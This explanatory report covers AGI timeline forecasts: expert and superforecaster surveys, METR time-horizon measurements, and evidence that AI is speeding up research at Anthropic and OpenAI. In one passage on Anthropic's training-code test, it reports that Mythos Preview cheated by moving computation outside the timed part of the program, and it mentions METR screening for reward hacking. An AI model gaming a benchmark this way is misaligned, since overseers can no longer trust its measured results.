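The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, began surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry. It also has about 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurately forecasting world events, and some 1,400 members of the public. The institute can ask the same people again and see whether they have changed their minds, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey.

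In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel answered questions about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

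The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Accounting for the 20% chance that it does not gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' even odds therefore fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

That is surprisingly late, because the panel's AGI needs no robots and so should be easier to build than HLMI, and the panel had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress than the researchers who put HLMI at 2047. Details of the definition partly explain the late date. The date would be later if a company had such a system for a year before selling it, or if a single occupation proved hard to automate. The experts must also expect their fellow panelists to recognise AGI when it comes. A footnote to the institute's post gives a different definition, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical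 tasks, which leaves some doubt about what the panelists had in mind.

The panelists gave much earlier dates for software. The institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, calls the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time its 80% time horizon. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Panelists expected the 80% time horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

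The institute repeated a question from the panel's first wave, which asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. Experts now give a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10, which is close to what other forecasters mean by transformative AI. They give about a 20% chance to AGI by about the same date. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other comes from medians, but they suggest that some panelists expect AI to transform society before it can do every office job.

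The answers to an earlier LEAP question were easy to misinterpret. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert said 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute first published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure of moderate progress, and expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would also answer 23%. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. The question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

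*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that most forecasts by the panel (LEAP) fell far short of lab leaders' warnings. Economists are more cautious still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that, in a separate survey that ended in February 2026, economists gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030 and expected American economic growth to stay close to its historical trend. LEAP's ninth wave, covered in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes and cybercrime, so the panel's spring 2026 dates for AGI remain its latest.

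### Safety specialists and crowd forecasts

People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner than AI researchers in general do. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the field, surveyed participants, and 59 let them publish their answers. The middle half of their median dates for AGI fell between about 2032 and 2037. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the corresponding range for full automation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120.

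The safety leaders were asked about a less demanding milestone than HLMI, which accounts for some of the difference in dates. Their close agreement probably owes more to self-selection, as it may among lab leaders, because someone who thought AGI was a century away would have little reason to make a career of AI safety. Forecasters can also agree on a median and still be very uncertain about the date. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

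Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one, has questions on a "weak" and a "strong" form of AGI. Each has resolution criteria, a fixed set of tests an AI must pass before the site counts the event as having happened. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for thresholds of this kind have fallen from 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030, even where the criteria include robotics. An AI could pass a fixed set of tests and still fail at many jobs, so this date should be earlier than the one for AGI as LEAP defines it. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and those who choose AGI questions are unlikely to be typical of researchers or forecasters in general.

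| Group | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | About 2032 to 2037 (middle half) |
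| Metaculus users | About 2025 | AGI by fixed tests | About 2030 |

### Why company leaders give earlier dates

Hassabis's latest range, late 2028 to late 2029, is about twenty years earlier than the LEAP median. Different definitions explain a few of those years at most. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a reasonable price, whereas Amodei's powerful AI could exist inside a single company. But Amodei requires a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners, and Hassabis requires one that could match Einstein, so in other respects the leaders' milestones are harder to reach.

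The age of the data probably matters more for the AI Impacts surveys than for LEAP. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had never used an agent that could work alone for hours, and their HLMI date had just moved by 13 years in a single year. LEAP's panelists answered in spring 2026, only four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Some have surely shortened their timelines since, as Hassabis did. But when the institute compared panelists' answers on AI's importance with their answers from nine months earlier, 74% had moved by no more than one point on the scale, and closing a gap of twenty years would take a much larger change.

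AI Impacts found some evidence, though not much, of the non-response bias that could arise if researchers who expect AGI soon were too busy to fill in its survey. Authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person it contacted. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a representative sample might have given a somewhat earlier date. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about risk had no special reason to accept or refuse. Lab leaders are a far more heavily selected group, for the reasons Ó hÉigeartaigh gives.

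Many respondents also gave the matter little thought. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey took about 15 minutes, and only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts regards the answers as rough estimates. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. This is a good reason to distrust 2047 and 2116 as exact dates, but it does not explain why superforecasters, who are practised at putting probabilities on uncertain events, also chose the late 2040s.

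Superforecasters, however, know less about the technology than the people who build it, who also see unreleased models. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two forecasts about AI research. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help. Both could be right, because an AI that could build its successor might still have to wait for chips. Clark also had nine more months of evidence. Even so, the two forecasts suggest that the next few years would go very differently.

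Clark's view is common among staff at the AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". As a petition, it doesn't measure what share of employees agree, and it gives no date for this automation. Access to the companies' own evidence doesn't settle the question, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

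Much of the gap appears to be a real disagreement about what happens after AI has mastered software. The median LEAP expert expects AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030 but AGI only in 2050, and superforecasters expect nearly the same delay between the two. Forecasters can agree about the near future but differ by decades about AGI. The research organisation Epoch AI found, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

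Lab leaders expect scaling and automated research to quickly extend AI's abilities from coding to everything else, but many researchers doubt at least part of this. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 researchers in March 2025, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Like LeCun, they were judging a method and gave no dates. Anyone who expects reliable software agents by 2030 and AGI twenty years later must think either that progress will slow a great deal or that most other work is far harder to automate than coding.

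## Extrapolating from measured capabilities

The case for expecting reliable software agents soon relies heavily on one graph. METR measures a software task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, then plots the length of task each new model can manage against the model's release date. The points have followed a fairly smooth curve since 2019, so forecasters can extend it to estimate when models will manage longer tasks. To estimate when AGI will arrive, they also have to judge how fast the curve will keep rising and whether progress on software carries over to other work.

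### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with results that a computer can score. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour.

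To estimate how long each task takes people, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about two and a half hours and the ordinary average is more than three and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time somebody took while checking the task for faults.

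METR's staff then connect the model to a scaffold, fix any spurious failures on a small practice set and run six independent attempts at every task in the main set. They also look for reward hacking, where the model gets a good score without doing the task as intended.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

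p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is 27 hours and b is 0.86 (an invented value). The model then has an 80% chance at tasks of 5.4 hours, a 42% chance at tasks of 40 hours and a 20% chance at tasks of 135 hours.

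A 27-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From 27 hours to a working year

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Up to then, the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

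Growth from one hour to 27 over twenty months is about 4.75 doublings, or one roughly every four months, which is close to METR's rate. Comparisons over shorter periods can mislead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Compared with 27 hours in November, this would suggest that growth had slowed to one doubling every eight months. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

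A task that takes a working year, or about 2,000 hours, is 74 times as long as one that takes 27 hours, so getting from one to the other takes about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these doublings would take 22 months and end in late 2028. At seven months each, they would take 43 months and end in mid-2030.

| Length of task | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
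|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |

Changing only the growth rate moves the projected date for AI to complete tasks that take a person a working year from before the start of 2030 to after it. METR (2026) gives the older trend's unrounded doubling time as 196 days, and using that instead of seven months brings the later date forward to spring 2030.

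Errors in the starting point matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the late 2028 date by about four months. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

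Paul Christiano, who founded the research group that METR grew out of, said in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years fit existing trends. That range, from early 2027 to early 2030, includes the earlier date for a working year and ends just before the later one. His claim is fairly weak, since longer timelines could fit the trends too, but it does mean that someone with a short timeline need not assume a sudden break from them.

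### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Mythos jump

A forecaster who thinks the recent speed-up will last should use a doubling time of about 3.6 months, while one who thinks it was a one-off should use about seven. The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a partial check because it covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tasks. Epoch AI combines results from about 40 benchmarks by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. This lets it compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

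The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review recorded in July, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says the index rose two to three times as fast after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. METR's doubling time roughly halved over a similar period, so the two measures agree fairly well.

Epoch AI found a speed-up on three metrics, which may agree partly because they all concentrate on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hardest on these subjects, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI did not see the same speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Forecasters also cannot derive a date for AGI from the index alone, because no particular score corresponds to AGI.

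On Anthropic's own version of the index, successive Claude models improved steadily for two years. Claude Mythos Preview then brought about six months' worth of progress in three months. Wiblin observes that if this pace had continued, AGI would arrive in half the time. But Anthropic's next model, which came two months later, was back on the old trend, even though staff had been using Mythos Preview heavily in their research.

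Wiblin attributes the jump to the size of Mythos Preview, which was, according to rumours he cites, perhaps five times as large as earlier Opus models. Anthropic had probably trained a model of that size earlier than the past trend predicted, so the gain in capability also came early. Companies train a new largest model every year or two, so on this account the index should jump each time and then return to its usual slope. A forecaster who measured the slope just after a jump would predict later advances too early.

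He based this on two data points and said that another speed-up in Anthropic's next release would be a big deal. The evidence since then favours faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's November assessment found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The uncertainty is large, from about 1.3 to 3 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

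Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, a single jump followed by a return to the old trend is now a less likely explanation than it was in July.

### From long software tasks to AGI

METR rejects the inference from its graph that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the graph often imply it. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the agents' work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

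Wiblin adds that AI is probably best at software, because the results are easy to check and companies have strong reasons to work on coding, which sells well and helps them develop AI.

When METR looked at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, it found that horizons there also grow exponentially but start from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. How much this variation delays AGI depends on whether the lagging fields improve as fast as software. If some essential kind of work lags behind software by a factor of 100 but improves at the same rate, it needs 6.6 extra doublings, which would take two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one. If it improves more slowly than software, the gap widens and the delay could be much longer.

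Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He compares success rates on work that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI with the horizons he would expect from the same models' scores on the Epoch index. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizons on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. A constant gap of 33 times would add about a year and a half at the fast rate, but Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Naam's gap has roughly tripled since June.

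That would be a serious problem for the extrapolation if it continued, but a few months of data from one company are weak evidence. Staff probably give harder work to better models, which would keep success rates down even as the models improved. Some of the work may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. His expected horizons are also conversions from another scale, which could explain part of the gap.

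METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers to use, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving. METR rated the designs from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier all were clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving.

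The people METR hires come to each task without knowing the code, like a new employee or a freelancer. Wiblin thinks someone who already knew it might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Compared with such a person, the 27-hour horizon would shrink to 2.7 hours. Making up the difference would take 3.3 doublings, or one year at the faster rate and just under two at the slower one. ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction, because METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates how long tasks take people. Counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

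Critics also object that a 50% success rate is too low, since an employee who failed half the time would not keep the job. METR chose 50% because its measurements are most precise there. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. On the invented curve above, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has a 99% horizon of only eight minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 27 hours would take another 7.7 doublings, or a little over two years at the faster rate. The true figure depends on the curve's shape at its far end, where METR has little data.

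Failures also tend to cluster in particular tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user can retry the mixed ones until the model succeeds, but retrying does not help with tasks it never completes. A company could therefore delegate a lot of work to such a model and still need people to do the rest.

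METR replies that the horizons for 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates, so it expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend. Another reply is that the slope of the trend matters more than its present level. This answers the objections about human times and reliability well. For example, suppose we require 80% success, which shortens the horizon by 2.3 doublings on the invented curve, and compare AI with people who are ten times as fast as METR's. The date when the horizon reaches a working year then moves from late 2028 to mid-2030 at the faster growth rate, and from mid-2030 to late 2033 at the slower one.

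Neither objection comes close to explaining why the LEAP experts expect AGI around 2050. A steep slope in software also does not refute the view that software tasks reveal very little about other work, since nobody has measured the slope for most of that work. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AGI.

### When the tests run out

By spring 2026, models had become too capable for METR's existing tasks to measure well. When METR added Mythos Preview to its graph in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to fit the curve precisely, so its horizon could be 20 hours or 60. Cotra, who works at METR, had already pointed out that the suite contained few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses.

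The tasks added in November extended the range, but Faisal reports that their human times are mostly estimates too. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible bias that would matter more than most. If METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong. Outsiders cannot test this without more data from METR.

Timing people properly takes far more labor as tasks get longer. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. With year-long tasks, it would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred working years. Waiting for the results would also be pointless, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in the year that one person needs to finish. Forecasters will therefore probably have to act on the possibility of a one-year horizon before anyone has properly measured one.

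### Whether growth should speed up or slow down

METR compared how well several curves fit the models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential curve, in which each doubling takes the same time, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a definite date. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing.

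There is still a good argument for expecting faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that could do everything as well as people would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. A two-year project also takes much the same skills as a one-year project, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. The AI Futures Project has long allowed for this in its forecasts. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working year in spring 2028, about five months earlier than on the plain exponential, and would become infinite by late 2029.

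Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models had already passed this easier range by March 2025, when the time horizon was about an hour, so it cannot explain the fast growth since then, which makes that growth more impressive.

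Capabilities could also grow faster because AI helps with AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation goes far beyond anything METR has measured, and it depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

The main argument for slower growth is that some of the recent gains are hard to repeat. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (January 2026), Wiblin said that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute per question, but the world did not have enough chips to increase that to ten or a hundred minutes in ordinary use. He wasn't confident in this argument, because whenever one method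 had stopped producing gains, companies had found something else to scale up.

The same analysis raised the possibility that AI could become able to do a job but still be too expensive to use, if it manages longer tasks only because developers let it use far more computing power. Wiblin reported that some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer. A user who needs two attempts for each success pays twice, and someone still has to check the result.

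By July Wiblin had decided that longer thinking had contributed less than he had believed. He cited an analysis by Anders Cairns Woodruff, which states in its title that AI's improvements "haven't come from it getting less affordable". High costs may still delay the use of AI in ordinary jobs, where employers compare its cost with a salary. They are less likely to delay its use in AI research, because companies racing to build the next model would pay much more than a salary for an agent that helped them build it first.

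## What AI companies observe when AI does their research

Forecasts that transformative AI will arrive early rely on automated AI research more than on any other ability, for two reasons. It could bring forward every other ability, whereas AI that could do a lawyer's work would transform the legal profession but leave the pace of AI development much as it was. It also faces few outside obstacles, because a company can set a model to work on its successor without needing a customer, a licence or a robot.

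The most direct evidence on whether this automation has begun comes from inside the companies. Forecasters call the factor by which AI speeds up people's work "uplift", and the uplift on one task can be much larger than the uplift on research as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher spends 60% of a project writing code and running experiments, and 40% deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments eight times as fast, the project takes 47.5% as long as before, an uplift of 2.1. Even if AI did them instantly, the uplift would be only 2.5. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and it matters here because companies have the most data on the parts of research that AI has sped up most.

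### Anthropic's records of its own work

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (Clark and Favaro, June 2026) tracks several measures of how much Claude contributes to the company's research.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | More than 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
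| Staff's estimate of their output, relative to having no AI | – | 4 (March 2026) |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of a small model's training code | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
| Selected cases where Claude's next step beat the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share. Anthropic counts only the merged lines that it can trace to Claude, and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Engineers now merge eight times as much code as in 2024, so if they wrote the other 20% themselves, they would be writing 1.6 times as much as they merged then. That is hard to believe when one employee reports not having written any code for about five months. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting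 scripts and experimental code.

But a larger share of the code does not necessarily mean faster research. Claude may write a hundred lines where a good engineer would have written twenty, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour, because it would not have assigned anyone to the work. People also still have to review much of what Claude writes, and this has become a new bottleneck.

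Clark and Favaro also look at whether the code works. A separate Claude model reads records of coding sessions and counts a session as a success if the agent clearly finished the job without correction. A lenient judge would inflate both the earlier and later figures, so the rise of 50 percentage points in six months is more informative than the 76% success rate. Whether the code is well written is a matter of opinion among staff, many of whom thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by May.

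The training-code test is closer to research. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again, much as a researcher would in a small experiment. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. *Section 2*, an online summary of the April system card for Mythos Preview, reports intermediate results of 17 times for Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Opus 4.6. (A system card is the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic excluded trials in which Mythos Preview cheated by moving the computation outside the timed part of the program.

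The starting code evidently leaves a lot of room for improvement, which real training code may not, so the figure of 52 does not measure how much faster Anthropic's actual training has become. The test does show that Claude has become far better than skilled people at a short optimisation problem when somebody else has chosen the goal and the measure of success.

The last row of the table measures how well a model chooses what to do next. Anthropic searched real sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It found 129, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

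These moments were chosen because the researcher went wrong, so a model could win by suggesting almost anything sensible. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If all research decisions resembled one set or the other, Claude would beat the researcher in half of them only if the researcher went wrong in more than two thirds. If the researcher went wrong in a quarter, Claude would win about 31% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence because every model faced the same moments, but it amounts to about 17 more cases in five months.

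### Staff estimates and controlled experiments

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI at all, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Limiting the question to those projects helps exclude extra, low-value work, but respondents still had to imagine working without AI, which they no longer do. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their answers and because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the company also admitted that early claims of large gains from the model had not held up.

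METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff more harshly. Its review of the company's February risk report concluded that the survey results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and how hard people find it to give calibrated answers. METR still considers surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, and ran its own in spring 2026. The 349 technical workers who answered reported that AI had made them faster by a median factor of about three, but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Someone who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour is six times as fast, but gains little if the chart wasn't very useful.

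An experiment can avoid self-reports. In METR's first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long the tasks took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers' own impressions of how much AI had helped them were unreliable.

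METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for those ten and by 4% for the 47 newcomers, or speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. Both confidence intervals include zero change.

METR does not trust these results much either. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably worsened these problems. It concludes that the true speed-up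 was probably higher than its estimate, but does not say by how much.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by someone outside METR, tried to account for the missing developers and tasks. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The author meant this figure to show how much selection might matter, not as a best guess.

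METR's experiments give strong reason to distrust developers' estimates, but they are a poor guide to the uplift inside an AI company in late 2026. They don't establish that the real gain at Anthropic is 1.2 when its staff estimate fourfold. METR's developers used the AI of 2025 on projects they knew well, while Anthropic's researchers were judging a much stronger model. Time per task also doesn't capture the gain from working on something else while several agents run. A developer with four agents could finish four times as many tasks in a week even if each took as long as before. METR found that its records of time spent were unreliable for developers who work this way.

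### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Running many agents at once has become normal at OpenAI. When it announced its automated research intern, OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that most of the median researcher's increase came after late July, and guesses that this was when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026).

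The 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, as eWeek points out, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent can do a day's work in an hour or run all day and achieve nothing. Spending on agents is slightly better evidence that they help, since a company short of chips probably wouldn't let its staff use so many on agents that didn't. But the spending could also reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

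OpenAI also found that its researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But the company also had many more chips, so agents may explain only part of the increase. The extra chips are a less plausible explanation for the drop in requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels. One team has stopped holding office hours because agents answer the questions instead. This saves time for both the people who asked and the experts who used to help them.

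Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, an earlier model than Astra, over a human research intern for most tasks. In May, Hassabis described much the same stage at Google DeepMind as "soft self-improvement".

### How much faster the models improve

A forecast depends on whether better models arrive sooner, and code, experiments and staff time are only inputs to that. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct attempt to measure the change in speed itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

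The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, which would make the company's acceleration look larger than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

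Progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast.

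Engineers merge eight times as much code, researchers estimate that they produce four times as much, and the models improve about twice as fast. Amdahl's law predicts roughly this pattern. The comparison slightly understates the gap, because the code and productivity figures date from spring and METR's assessment from autumn, when the models were better. A forecaster who put the eightfold or fourfold figure into a model of AI progress would badly overestimate how fast AI improves. But a doubling is a very large effect for a technology that could hardly write a working program a few years ago, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

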